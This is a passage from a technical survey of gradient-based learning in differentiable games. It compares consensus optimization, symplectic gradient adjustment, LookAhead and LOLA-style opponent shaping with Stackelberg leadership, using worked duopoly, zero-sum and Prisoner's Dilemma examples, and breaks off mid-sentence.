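H is zero at the fixed points and positive everywhere else, so both players could simply descend H and ignore their losses. Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, found that this worked badly in practice. Descent on H can get stuck at a local minimum where ξ is not zero, and it is just as happy to end at a player's worst point as at its best. They therefore keep the original gradient and add descent on H to it:

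ξ + λJᵀξ,

where λ is now the strength of the correction. Each player in effect adds λH to its own loss, so both have a reason to seek a point where neither wants to move. The name "consensus optimization" refers to this shared term.

To see why it stops the circling, look at the matrix that governs motion near a fixed point. For naive learners this is J, and after the correction it is J + λJᵀJ. For any nonzero vector u,

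uᵀ(J + λJᵀJ)u = uᵀJu + λ|Ju|².

At a stable fixed point, the first term is at least zero, and the second is positive because J is invertible. All the eigenvalues then have positive real parts, so players who start nearby converge to the fixed point if their steps are small enough. A larger λ also weakens the rotation relative to the pull toward the fixed point, which allows larger steps.

Mescheder and colleagues tested the method on a ring of eight clusters, with λ = 10 and 20,000 training steps. Naive learners jumped between clusters without settling, while consensus optimization converged smoothly to the ring. Near the end of training most eigenvalues of J lay very close to the imaginary axis, where p is almost zero, and the correction moved them away from it. So these networks do seem to have the same cycling problem as the small examples.

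The trouble is that λ|Ju|² is positive at every fixed point with an invertible J, whether or not anyone would want to end up there. In *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, Letcher and colleagues show this with two players who share the loss

L1 = L2 = −(κ/2)(x² + y²), with κ > 0.

The origin is the worst point for both. Here ξ = −κ(x, y) and Jᵀξ = κ²(x, y), so the corrected gradient is

κ(λκ − 1)(x, y).

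Once λ exceeds 1/κ the sign flips, and with small enough steps the players converge to the maximum. With κ = 2, λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance. Similarly, naive learners escape the saddle at the origin of the shared loss L1 = L2 = xy, but consensus optimization makes it an attractor once λ exceeds 1.

The original paper warned that a high λ could stabilise bad points in this way. The 2018 paper by Mescheder and colleagues adds that this is usually harmless in simple examples but can be a problem for deep networks. A designer could keep λ small, but how small it must be depends on curvatures that vary from place to place, and a small λ also does less to reduce the cycling.

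Consensus optimization can slow convergence even near good fixed points. In a potential game with curvatures of 1 and 10, setting λ = 1 changes them to 2 and 110. The ratio between them rises from 10 to 55, and gradient descent is slow when that ratio is large. Letcher and colleagues conclude that the method makes poor use of the symmetric part of J.

### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues accordingly drop the symmetric part from the correction. Symplectic gradient adjustment, or SGA, is

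ξ + λAᵀξ.

"Symplectic" also comes from the mathematics of classical mechanics. For two scalar players, with w = (b − c)/2, player 1's corrected gradient is D1L1 − λw·D2L2 and player 2's is D2L2 + λw·D1L1. The added vector is ξ rotated by 90 degrees and scaled by λw.

Letcher and colleagues judge a correction by five desiderata. The players move against the corrected gradient, so its direction should satisfy the following:

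1. Its inner product with ξ is a positive multiple of |ξ|².
2. In a potential game, its inner product with the gradient of φ is a positive multiple of that gradient's squared length.
3. In a Hamiltonian game, the same holds for the gradient of H.
4. Near a stable fixed point, where S is positive definite, it makes no larger an angle with the gradient of H than ξ does.
5. Near an unstable fixed point, where S is negative definite, it makes no smaller an angle with the gradient of H than ξ does.

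Naive learning fails only the third requirement, and consensus optimization meets only the third and fourth. SGA with a positive λ meets the first because Aᵀξ is perpendicular to ξ, the second because A is zero in a potential game, and the third because Aᵀξ is the gradient of H in a Hamiltonian game. The problem with the shared loss −(κ/2)(x² + y²) also disappears, because SGA there is gradient descent and moves away from the maximum.

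Letcher and colleagues prove that SGA converges to a stable fixed point from nearby if the steps are small enough and λ lies between 0 and 4/s, where s is the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S at that point. The proof looks at whether the corrected gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient of H, which works out as

ξᵀSξ + λξᵀASξ + λ|Aᵀξ|².

The outer terms are never negative near a stable fixed point. The middle term can be negative unless AS = SA, but the bound on λ keeps it from outweighing the others. If all the eigenvalues of S are equal, s is zero and any positive λ works. They also prove that when λ and the step sizes are small, learners that start at random points near a strict saddle almost never converge to it.

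In the game with eigenvalues 1 ± 10i, SGA with λ = 0.1 changes the gradient from (x + 10y, y − 10x) to (11x + 9y, 11y − 9x). This raises the largest workable step size from about 0.02 to about 0.11. When Letcher and colleagues ran this game, naive learning converged extremely slowly at a step size of 0.01 and diverged at 0.032 and 0.1. SGA converged faster at 0.01 and 0.032 and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

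When small adversarial networks were trained on a grid of 16 clusters, naive learners failed completely, while SGA and consensus optimization both recovered the grid. In another test, the data formed a round cloud in 75 dimensions. An ordinary network learned the cloud's spread in about one direction and almost none of it in the other 74, whereas SGA got the spread roughly right in all 75.

SGA adds computation equivalent to about two gradient calculations per step. Vater and colleagues reduce this by estimating the mixed derivatives from successive gradients. On a small network modelled on CLIP, a system that matches images to text, their method reached similar losses in less time than a version of SGA that writes out the mixed derivatives in full, but there are ways to run SGA with less computation than that. Their theoretical results may last longer than this speed comparison, since they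 give explicit bounds on the step size and λ, with global convergence when the losses are quadratic.

Knowing how much of a game is potential and how much is Hamiltonian does not determine which method to use. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) reports experiments in which such a decomposition was not enough to predict how algorithms behaved. One reason to expect this is that the middle term above depends on how S and A interact as well as on their sizes.

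### Choosing the sign of λ

A positive λ can still pull players into a bad point if the point repels them weakly and turns them strongly. Letcher and colleagues give the example

L1 = −εx²/2 − xy, L2 = −εy²/2 + xy,

with ε small and positive. Each player's own loss has a maximum at the origin. SGA's corrected gradient is

(λ − ε)(x, y) + (1 + ελ)(−y, x),

so the players spiral inwards, given small steps, whenever λ exceeds ε. A negative λ would push them out.

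Their remedy is to give λ the sign of the product

(ξ · ∇H)(Aᵀξ · ∇H).

The first factor equals ξᵀSξ, so it is positive or zero near a stable fixed point and negative near an unstable one. The second factor is positive when the correction points down H, towards a fixed point. The players should keep adding the correction if both factors are positive, and subtract it if the first is negative and the second positive, as in the example. With this rule, SGA also meets the fourth and fifth desiderata.

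The rule does not determine the sign of λ in a purely Hamiltonian game, where ξᵀSξ is zero. The published algorithm therefore adds a small positive constant to a scaled version of the product, which makes λ positive by default. Near a saddle, ξᵀSξ can have either sign, so the rule is unreliable.

The first factor, ξ · ∇H, can fix consensus optimization on its own. "Aligned" consensus optimization adds |λ|Jᵀξ when ξ · ∇H is positive and subtracts it when ξ · ∇H is negative, so the maximum of −(κ/2)(x² + y²) repels the players again. The aligned version did slightly better than the original in the 16-cluster experiment.

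### LookAhead

LookAhead starts from a player's forecast of the other's next move. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that each player should compute its gradient at the place where the other player is about to be. In terms of losses, player 1 expects player 2 to move to y − α·D2L2, where α is the look-ahead rate, and follows

D1L1(x, y − α·D2L2) ≈ D1L1 − α·D12L1·D2L2.

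The approximation is exact when D1L1 is linear in y. Player 2 does the same, and together their gradient is

ξ − αJ°ξ,

where J° is J with its diagonal blocks set to zero. Player 1 treats the forecast as a fixed number. It does not consider that a different x would have led player 2 to take a different step.

Zhang and Lesser studied two players who repeatedly choose between two actions, each adjusting the probability of its first action. When the players' interests conflict, bc is negative and, in the limit of small steps, the eigenvalues governing naive learning are purely imaginary, so the strategies cycle. The forecast adds a real part proportional to αbc, which makes them spiral inward instead. Zhang and Lesser proved that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if α is small enough, even if only one player forecasts and the other learns naively. Letcher and colleagues later named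 the method LookAhead in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* and extended local convergence to all differentiable games.

If α is too large, the players can settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose x and y are probabilities and

L1 = 2.1x − 2xy, L2 = −y.

Player 2 always raises y, so y ends at 1. Player 1's gradient is then 0.1, so player 1 should lower x to 0. But with α = 0.1, player 1 forecasts that y will rise to 1.1, which is impossible for a probability. Its gradient there would be −0.1, so it raises x to 1 and stays there. The guarantee that a matrix adds no resting points therefore fails at the edges of a bounded set, where players can stop even though ξ is not zero. Zhang and Lesser rule this out by requiring α to be small enough that the forecast never reverses a gradient's sign at the edge.

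Zhang and Lesser's practical version of forecasting doesn't require a player to know the other player's loss, because it estimates the quantities it needs from the player's own rewards. Song, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step*, shrink the forecast length during learning and prove convergence to Nash equilibria without assuming infinitely small steps.

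### One game, four algorithms

In the cycling game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, consensus optimization and SGA both add λ(x, y) to the simultaneous gradient, and LookAhead adds α(x, y). LOLA adds 2α(x, y), half from its forecast of the other player's step and half from its shaping term.

If a correction adds m(x, y) and the step size is η, one step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − ηm)² + η². The table gives this factor for η = 0.1.

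| | Added to (y, −x) | Factor per step |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | nothing | 1.01 |
| Consensus optimization, λ = 1 | (x, y) | 0.82 |
| SGA, λ = 1 | (x, y) | 0.82 |
| LookAhead, α = 0.1 | 0.1(x, y) | 0.9901 |
| LOLA, α = 0.1 | 0.2(x, y) | 0.9704 |

The differences in speed come entirely from the chosen constants. LookAhead with α = 1 and LOLA with α = 0.5 would both match SGA exactly.

This agreement holds in every two-player zero-sum game, not only xy. The two off-diagonal blocks of J are each other's negative transpose, so J° equals A and LookAhead is SGA with λ = α. LOLA's shaping term is built from D2L1, the other player's effect on one's own loss, and D21L2. When L2 = −L1, both have the opposite sign to the corresponding quantities in LookAhead's correction, so their product is the same. To first order, LOLA is then LookAhead with twice the look-ahead rate. We therefore cannot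 use an experiment on a zero-sum game to show that an algorithm shapes its opponent, however well it converges.

### Does the correction serve the player who makes it?

Letcher and colleagues object that SGA may lead players to act against their own interest, because it puts stability ahead of each player's loss. This happens in the game xy. At (1, −0.5) player 1's gradient is −0.5, so raising x would lower its loss. SGA with λ = 1 changes that gradient to 0.5, so player 1 lowers x instead. The first desideratum does not prevent this, because it constrains only the players' joint direction.

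But LookAhead with α = 1 prescribes the same step, and its rationale is selfish. If player 2's step is as long as forecast, y will rise from −0.5 to 0.5, and once y is positive, a lower x is better for player 1. In zero-sum games, the objection is therefore partly about how to describe the step.

It has more force outside zero-sum games. Take L1 = x²/2 and L2 = y²/2 + xy. Player 2's choice has no effect on player 1's loss, so player 1 should go to x = 0 and stay there. At x = 0 and y = 1, SGA gives player 1 a gradient of λ/2 and moves it off its optimum, and consensus optimization moves it too. LookAhead leaves player 1 at x = 0, because D12L1 is zero and predicting y doesn't help player 1.

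Whether this matters depends on who controls the players. Letcher and colleagues write in *Differentiable Game Mechanics* that "the players are but a means to an end". That is a fair defence for a generative adversarial network, where one designer trains both players and wants good images. But it gives an independent player no reason to adopt SGA. Of the three methods, such a player could plausibly choose only LookAhead, and only if it can forecast the other players' updates well.

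### What moves a fixed point

The three corrected gradients are (I + λJᵀ)ξ, (I + λAᵀ)ξ and (I − αJ°)ξ, where I is the identity matrix. If the bracketed matrix is invertible, the corrected gradient is zero only where ξ is zero, so the correction adds no resting points either. SGA's matrix is always invertible. Consensus optimization's matrix is singular when −1/λ is an eigenvalue of J. With the shared loss −(κ/2)(x² + y²), this happens at λ = 1/κ, where the corrected gradient vanishes everywhere and the players stay wherever they are. For two scalar players, LookAhead's matrix is singular when α²bc = 1, which a small α avoids.

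The leader's gradient cannot in general be written this way, because it contains D2L1. The entries of ξ are only the derivatives of each player's loss with respect to its own action, so they don't include D2L1, which can be nonzero at a fixed point. At the duopoly's Nash equilibrium (4, 4), both entries of ξ are zero, but D2L1 is 4 because each extra unit from player 2 reduces player 1's revenue by 4. The leader's gradient there is −2 and LOLA's shaping term, −α·D2L1·D21L2, is −4α, so both lead player 1 to raise its output. The other three corrections are zero at this point, and SGA matches naive learning everywhere in the game because the duopoly is a potential game.

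The same difference shows up if player 2's production also pollutes player 1's water, adding 4y to L1. Player 1 cannot change this cost by itself, so neither ξ nor J changes, and consensus optimization, SGA and LookAhead all still rest at (4, 4). A leader responds to the new cost by raising its output from 6 to 8, and player 2 cuts back from 3 to 2.

Zero-sum games are the exception. In these games D2L1 = −D2L2, so D2L1 is an entry of ξ up to sign and is zero at a fixed point. Neither the leader's gradient nor LOLA therefore moves the fixed point, though either may change whether the players converge to it.

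In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's loss depends mainly on the other player's choices. Letcher and colleagues ran 300 training runs with each method and found that players using consensus optimization, SGA or LookAhead mostly defected, as naive learners do, while those using LOLA mostly learned tit-for-tat.

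## Opponent shaping, and when it amounts to leading

LookAhead and LOLA players predict the same step by the other player, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LookAhead players mostly defect while LOLA players mostly learn tit-for-tat. LOLA's gradient contains an extra term that has the same form, except for one factor, as the correction that separates a Stackelberg leader from a naive learner. How close a shaper comes to leading depends mostly on that factor.

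### The three terms of LOLA's gradient

A LOLA player assumes that its opponent is a naive learner about to take a step of size α. In the formulation of Foerster and colleagues, translated from rewards into losses, player 1 minimises its loss as it will stand after that step:

L1(x, y − α·D2L2(x, y)).

Here x appears twice. It affects player 1's loss directly, and it also affects the forecast, because player 2's gradient depends on x. For small α the expression is approximately L1 − α·D2L1·D2L2, and the product rule gives its derivative in x:

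D1L1 − α·D12L1·D2L2 − α·D2L1·D21L2.

The first term, D1L1, is player 1's own gradient. The middle term is LookAhead's correction, called the anticipation term, and the last is the shaping term. If x changes, player 2's gradient changes by D21L2 and player 2's next step changes by −α times that amount. Multiplying by D2L1 gives the resulting change in player 1's loss.

The duopoly shows how much the choice of terms matters. Suppose the firms produce x = 4 and y = 7, and player 1 uses α = 1/2. Its own gradient is 3, the anticipation term is −3 and the shaping term is −2.

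| Method | Terms | Player 1's gradient | Player 1's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | own | 3 | falls |
| LookAhead | own, anticipation | 0 | stays at 4 |
| Original LOLA | own, shaping | 1 | falls a little |
| Taylor LOLA | own, anticipation, shaping | −2 | rises |

Player 2 is overproducing and is about to cut its output to 4. A LookAhead player is already producing the best reply to 4, so it doesn't change its output. A Taylor LOLA player also accounts for the fact that each extra unit it makes will lower player 2's next output by half a unit, so it produces more.

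Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to isolate the effect of steering the opponent, and left the consequences for later work. Letcher and colleagues restored it in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which blends LookAhead with LOLA and needs both terms. A third version, exact LOLA, skips the Taylor approximation and differentiates L1(x, y − α·D2L2) directly. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) defines it alongside the Taylor version. Exact LOLA evaluates D1L1 and D2L1 at the forecast value of y, rather than at the current value as Taylor LOLA does.

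In the duopoly the exact and Taylor versions agree, because player 1's loss is linear in y. They differ in the game L1 = −x² + 3y²/2, L2 = xy + y²/2, where players using the leader's gradient converge only if the follower learns more than twice as fast as the leader. With α = 1 the forecast is y − (x + y) = −x, which is player 2's best response. The exact LOLA gradient is then x, and the players converge even if both learn at the same speed. The original and Taylor versions both give the leader's gradient, −2x − 3y, and at equal speeds the players spiral away.

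Specialists have confused anticipation with shaping. Schäfer and Anandkumar claimed in 2019 that a simplified form of their algorithm, competitive gradient descent, coincided with LOLA. Willi and colleagues proved that the simplified form coincides with LookAhead instead. Like LookAhead, competitive gradient descent ends in mutual defection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A step size in place of an inverse curvature

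The leader's gradient and the original LOLA gradient differ in one factor:

leader: D1L1 − D2L1 · (D22L2)⁻¹ · D21L2

LOLA: D1L1 − D2L1 · α · D21L2

When Fiez and colleagues introduced their Stackelberg learning rule, they noted that LOLA's update would become the leader's if player 2 used a "Newton" step size, equal to the inverse of its own curvature. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (2021) describes the relation the same way. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, goes further and calls every opponent-shaping method in the literature an approximation to the leader's extra term.

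How good an approximation one step gives is easy to work out when the follower's loss is quadratic. Let

L2 = (h/2)(y − kx)², with h > 0.

Player 2's best response is y = kx, so k is the slope of its true response and h is its curvature. Its gradient is h(y − kx), and after one step of size α it reaches

(1 − αh)y + αh·kx.

The slope of this forecast in x is αh·k, so one anticipated step captures a fraction αh of the true response. When α = 1/h, the step lands exactly on the best response. The shaper underestimates its influence when α is smaller than 1/h and overestimates it when α is larger.

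At α = 1/h the anticipation term is also useful. The duopoly has h = 2, so α = 1/2. The original LOLA gradient is then 3x/2 + y − 12, which equals the leader's gradient and has the same weakness when player 2 is far from its best response. The Taylor LOLA gradient is x − 6, the slope of the leader's loss x²/2 − 6x once player 2 has fully responded, and it is correct for any y. A leader who uses the leader's gradient needs a fast follower to keep y close to r(x), but a shaper with the anticipation term can compute r(x) instead.

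A drawback of replacing the inverse curvature with α is that the α needed to match a leader depends on the units of y. Suppose player 2 in the duopoly controls z, with y = 2z. The market is the same, but D2L1 and D21L2 both double, so LOLA's shaping term becomes four times as large for the same α. The leader's correction doesn't change, because it divides by the curvature, which also becomes four times as large. The shaper would now need α = 1/8 to match a leader.

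Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that what LOLA players learn in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can depend on how their strategies are parameterised. When they rewrote each player's five parameters using an invertible linear transformation, LOLA players no longer learned tit-for-tat, even though they could still express exactly the same strategies. In another test, neural networks with different weights but identical behaviour had very different strategies after a single LOLA update.

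POLA replaces each gradient step with a small optimisation problem. Player 1 assumes that player 2 will minimise its own loss plus a penalty for changing its behaviour, and player 1 chooses its strategy in the same way. The penalty measures the change in strategies rather than in parameters, so the ideal update does not depend on how the players parameterise their strategies.

In a simplified version of player 2's problem, with the quadratic loss above and a penalty of (β/2)(y′ − y)² for moving from y to y′, the slope of player 2's response is h/(h + β) times the true slope. This factor lies between 0 and 1 for any positive β, so the shaper cannot overestimate its influence, as it can with a gradient step. The reduced slope is also the one Fiez and colleagues use when they replace (D22L2)⁻¹ with (D22L2 + λI)⁻¹, if λ = β. A leader who adds a large λ to regularize the inverse is therefore close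 to a LOLA player with α = 1/λ.

In some games α works better than the inverse curvature. In the game L1 = xy, L2 = −xy, player 2's curvature is zero, so the leader's gradient is undefined, but the original LOLA gradient, y + αx, draws the players inwards. In the game L1 = x² − 3y²/2, L2 = xy − y²/2, player 2's curvature is negative, and the leader's gradient drew the players to a false equilibrium at the origin. With the original LOLA gradient, 2x + 3αy, the origin repels the players for every α ≥ 0. Because α is positive, a LOLA player always forecasts a step in the direction that a naive opponent will take.

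### One shaper in the duopoly

Now let player 1 use LOLA while player 2 remains a naive learner. They come to rest only when player 2's gradient is zero, so that y = (12 − x)/2. The anticipation term contains player 2's gradient and vanishes too, which means that all three versions of LOLA have the same resting point. It satisfies

2x + y − 12 − αx = 0.

Substituting for y gives

x = 12/(3 − 2α).

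| α | x | y | Price | Profit of the shaper | Profit of the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1/4 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 3/4 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With small enough steps, the players converge to this point for any α below 3/2. At α = 0 the shaper is a naive learner and ends at the Nash equilibrium. At α = 1/2 it reaches the leader's output and profit. Above α = 1/2 it produces too much, because its update assumes that player 2 cuts output by α units for each extra unit the shaper produces, when player 2 actually cuts only half a unit. At α = 3/4 its profit has fallen back to the Nash level of 16, so a larger α leaves it worse off than not shaping. At α = 1 it drives player 2 out of the market and sells 12 units at a price of zero.

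Player 2's actual step size does not appear in the formula. Willi and colleagues define α as the learning rate that a player assumes for its opponent, and this assumption can be wrong. In this game, the correct value is usually not the shaper's best choice. If player 2 takes steps of 0.01, a shaper that sets α = 0.01 settles at about 4.03 and gains almost nothing. It would do much better with α = 0.5, fifty times the true value.

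This is because the shaper forecasts only one step ahead, while its output at a resting point stays fixed. Player 2's response starts small and grows each round until it reaches half a unit for each unit of change in the shaper's output. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists as one of LOLA's main limitations that a LOLA player considers only the immediate effect on its opponent's update. In the duopoly, a deliberately inaccurate α can make up for the short horizon.

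Economists studied similar assumptions long before machine learning researchers did. In models of "conjectural variations", each firm holds a belief about how its rival's output will respond to its own, and the belief is consistent if the rival does respond that way. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* traces gradient methods with opponent modelling back to this idea. The LOLA player in the duopoly conjectures a slope of −α, which is consistent only when α = 1/2, since player 2's true slope is −1/2.

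### Looking further ahead

A shaper can also avoid the short horizon by forecasting more steps. Each step of size α multiplies the quadratic follower's distance from its best response by 1 − αh. After m steps the forecast has slope

k(1 − (1 − αh)^m),

which approaches the true slope k as m grows, provided αh is between 0 and 2. The table applies this to the duopoly with α = 0.1, so that αh = 0.2.

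| Anticipated steps | Share of the true response | Shaper's output at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.29 |
| 5 | 67% | 5.16 |
| 10 | 89% | 5.69 |
| 20 | 99% | 5.97 |

The same holds when y is a vector and the loss is not quadratic, as long as the follower is already at its best response when the forecast starts. The inverse of the follower's curvature matrix can be written as an infinite sum, known as a Neumann series:

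(D22L2)⁻¹ = α[I + (I − αD22L2) + (I − αD22L2)² + …].

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022) reviews a 2020 result by Lorraine and colleagues that differentiating through m gradient steps equals keeping the first m terms. LOLA keeps only the first term, α times the identity matrix. *On Training Implicit Models* (2021) describes the same one-step shortcut in a different setting. It adds that memory and computation grow linearly with the number of steps, but that using only a few steps can bias the result.

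The bias is worst where the follower's loss is nearly flat. Suppose its curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and α = 0.1. One step captures the whole response in the steep direction but only 1 per cent in the flat one, where even a hundred steps capture only 63 per cent. Raising α doesn't help much, because the forecast diverges in the steep direction once α exceeds 0.2. Neural networks often have directions this flat, so a shaper that looks many steps ahead may still be far from leading in some of them.

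Researchers had tried looking many steps ahead before LOLA. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) trained an image generator against the discriminator as it would be after K further updates, and differentiated through those updates. K = 0 is ordinary training, and as K grows the generator's objective approaches its loss against a best-responding discriminator. One test used images of three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced about 31 of the combinations without looking ahead, 65 with one step, 236 with five and 327 with ten. With a larger discriminator, it produced 628 without looking ahead, 524 with one step and 817, again the most, with ten.

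*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) also looks many steps ahead, but it requires the shaper to keep its strategy fixed while the other player learns. The algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, a naive learner starts from random parameters and takes a series of gradient steps. In the outer loop, the shaper adds up its own returns over the whole series, differentiates the total through every one of the learner's steps, and updates its strategy once. The process then restarts with a new learner. In the experiments on repeated two-player games, the learner took 50 steps for each of the shaper's 10,000 updates.

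Because the shaper counts its returns throughout the learning process, its goal differs slightly from a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the duopoly, if player 2's starting output averages 4 and it learns with a step size of 0.1, the shaper's average profit is highest at an output of about 4.77 over 10 rounds and about 5.64 over 50. This output approaches the leader's 6 as the number of rounds grows. A shaper that considered only player 2's final output would choose almost exactly 6 with 50 rounds. The lower outputs are not mistakes, since a player that keeps meeting new learners should care about its profits while they learn.

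Balaguer and colleagues compared their shaper, the Good Shepherd, with LOLA and several fixed strategies in twelve repeated games, and measured how much each earned while a naive opponent learned. The Good Shepherd matched the best alternative in eleven games and clearly beat it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This suggests that the longer horizon matters in practice, though the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of holding the strategy fixed.

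### The claim that shaping algorithms approximate Stackelberg strategies

Levi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Danger Of Arrogance*, fit these algorithms into a single scheme. A Stackelberg strategy involves two optimisations: player 2 chooses the best y for a given x, and player 1 chooses the best x given that response. Both are usually too hard to solve exactly, so a learner must approximate them. Levi and colleagues show that different approximations give different known algorithms:

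- One gradient step for each player, with the response treated as a constant, gives LookAhead.
- Differentiating through the response as well gives exact LOLA.
- Approximating player 1's loss to first order gives LOLA.
- Interpolating between LOLA and LookAhead gives SOS.
- Many steps for player 2 and one for player 1 give the Good Shepherd.

The derivations are correct and make the differences between the algorithms easy to see, but it is less clear that every algorithm on the list approximates a Stackelberg strategy. An approximation should get closer to its target as it is refined, and LookAhead does not. Even with a perfect forecast of player 2's best response and unlimited steps of its own, a LookAhead player in the duopoly treats player 2's output as a constant when it chooses x, ignoring how x affects that output, so it settles at 4, the Nash output. Levi and colleagues themselves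 describe LookAhead as aware of the opponent's update without shaping it.

The same objection applies to SaGa, a new algorithm derived from the scheme. A SaGa player samples random strategies for its opponent, picks the one that would serve the opponent best, and takes a gradient step as if that strategy were fixed. Sampling gives a better estimate of the opponent's best response than one gradient step does, but in the duopoly SaGa would also lead to the Nash equilibrium.

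The objection fails in zero-sum games because the leader's extra term disappears once the follower is at its best response. Metz and colleagues note that in their method, the term that captures the discriminator's reaction goes to zero as the number of anticipated steps goes to infinity. A player with a perfect forecast therefore has the same gradient as a leader, whether or not it differentiates through the response. The term still matters when the forecast is imperfect, and Metz and colleagues got better results by differentiating through the discriminator's steps than by using only the forecast.

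LOLA passes the test that LookAhead fails, because a better forecast turns it into a leader. How close an ordinary LOLA player comes to leading, though, depends on αh. In the duopoly with α = 0.01, it settles far closer to the Nash output than to the leader's. SOS ends up even further from the leader's output. Letcher and colleagues designed it to stop only at the game's own fixed points, so in the duopoly it can settle only at (4, 4).

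A Stackelberg leader commits to one x and the follower responds to it, whereas a LOLA player revises x in every round. Letcher and colleagues also object that LOLA assumes player 2 will respond to the new x, which player 2 cannot see until the next round. This delay hardly matters near a resting point, where x barely changes. Whether the shaper would stay there if player 2 refused to adapt matters more.

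In the duopoly, that depends on which version of LOLA player 1 uses. With α = 1/2, both the original and the Taylor versions lead player 1 to produce 6 units against a naive follower. Now suppose player 2 produces 6 units whatever player 1 does. The original LOLA gradient, 3x/2 + y − 12, is then zero at x = 4, so player 1 cuts its output to 4 and player 2 earns 12 instead of the follower's 9. The Taylor LOLA gradient, x − 6, does not depend on y, so player 1 keeps producing 6 units, as a committed leader would, and the price falls to zero. At other values of α, player 1 does respond to player 2's output under the Taylor version. With α = 1/4, for example, it cuts its output by a third of a unit for each unit that player 2 adds, compared with half a unit for a naive learner.

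A LOLA player can therefore be as firmly committed as a true leader, but only with the right step size and the anticipation term. The Good Shepherd keeps the shaper's strategy fixed by design throughout its inner loop, so it is the closest of the listed algorithms to what Stackelberg described.

### Does shaping move the resting points?

In the duopoly, shaping moves the resting point from 4 to 12/(3 − 2α). This contradicts a remark by Fiez and colleagues that LOLA's extra term changes only the directions in which the players move and the set of starting points from which they reach a given stable point. If that were so, the resting points would stay where they are.

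The remark does hold if α shrinks to zero along with the players' step sizes, because the shaping term then disappears in the limit and the shaper ends up at 4. However, Fiez and colleagues state LOLA with constant step sizes. They then write that in zero-sum games, "however", LOLA has the same resting points as naive learning, so they seem to concede that it need not in other games.

For zero-sum games they are right, because the shaping term vanishes at every fixed point. It can still decide whether a fixed point attracts the players at all. Take

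L1 = −x²/2 + xy − y²/4, L2 = −L1.

Player 2's best response is y = 2x, which leaves player 1 with a loss of x²/2, so the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y = 0 player 1 can lower its loss by moving in either direction. Naive learners taking equal small steps move away from the origin. If player 1 uses the original version of LOLA instead, the players converge to the origin once α exceeds 1/2, even though α would have to be 2 to match the leader's gradient. So in zero-sum games, a shaper can reach the leader's equilibrium even with a poor estimate of the follower's curvature.

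Zero-sum games provide poor evidence of shaping, because a LookAhead player can match LOLA in them by doubling its look-ahead rate. Garrido-Merchán nevertheless uses one to illustrate the shaping term, with rewards of xy for player 1 and −xy for player 2. When only player 1 anticipates the other's step and differentiates through it, with a step size of 0.1, the players' distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.707 to 0.502 in 50 steps. He calls the whole correction shaping, although half of it is anticipation. With anticipation alone, the players would circle the equilibrium on a closed path, so they approach it here only because of the shaping half.

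### When a shaper is a leader

With scalar parameters, a LOLA player and a naive follower rest where D2L2 = 0 and

D1L1 = α·D2L1·D21L2.

A leader and its follower rest where D2L2 = 0 and

D1L1 = (1/h)·D2L1·D21L2,

where h is again the follower's curvature. A point satisfies both only if

(α − 1/h)·D2L1·D21L2 = 0,

so at least one of the three factors must be zero.

If D21L2 is zero, player 1 does not affect player 2's gradient. The shaper and the leader then agree only because both act like naive learners.

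If D2L1 is zero, a small change in player 2's choice makes no difference to player 1, so player 1 has nothing to gain from steering player 2. This is true at every fixed point of a zero-sum or shared-loss game, because D2L1 equals player 2's own gradient up to sign, and that gradient is zero at a fixed point. Any α therefore gives the right fixed points in these games, although α still affects whether the players converge to them.

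In other games the shaper needs α = 1/h, where h is the curvature. In the duopoly the curvature is 2 everywhere, so α = 1/2 works from any starting point. In most games the curvature varies, and α has to equal 1/h at the equilibrium, which the shaper has not yet found. When y is a vector, a single α cannot match several different curvatures, so the shaper has to estimate the inverse of the whole curvature matrix or look many steps ahead.

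Even if a shaper matches a leader exactly, this guarantees only that its gradient is zero where the leader's would be. Such a point must also meet the curvature conditions to be a Stackelberg equilibrium. The shaper also has the same difficulties as the leader in general-sum games, and may never converge.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma falls well short of these conditions. Each player's loss depends heavily on the other's strategy, so D2L1 is generally far from zero. The follower has five parameters with different curvatures, and the squashing function that produces its probabilities flattens near 0 and 1. A value of α that suits a follower whose probabilities are near one half will therefore capture much less of the response of a follower that almost always defects.

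## What the follower must be like for leadership to work

The leader's gradient and LOLA's shaping term both contain second derivatives of the follower's loss, so a player can compute them only if it knows that loss. Both also assume that the follower responds soon enough, by a known rule, and without any plan of its own. A player that meets an independent opponent usually knows none of this, but it may still lead if it can infer enough from the opponent's behaviour.

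### Holding still so that the follower can respond

*Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) gives a method called Hi-C that uses only the leader's own loss and the follower's visible choices. The leader shifts its choice slightly, holds it for a number of rounds while the follower adapts, and then observes its own loss.

With a single parameter x, the leader tosses a coin to set Δ to 1 or −1. It plays x + δΔ for k rounds, notes the follower's last choice y, and changes x to

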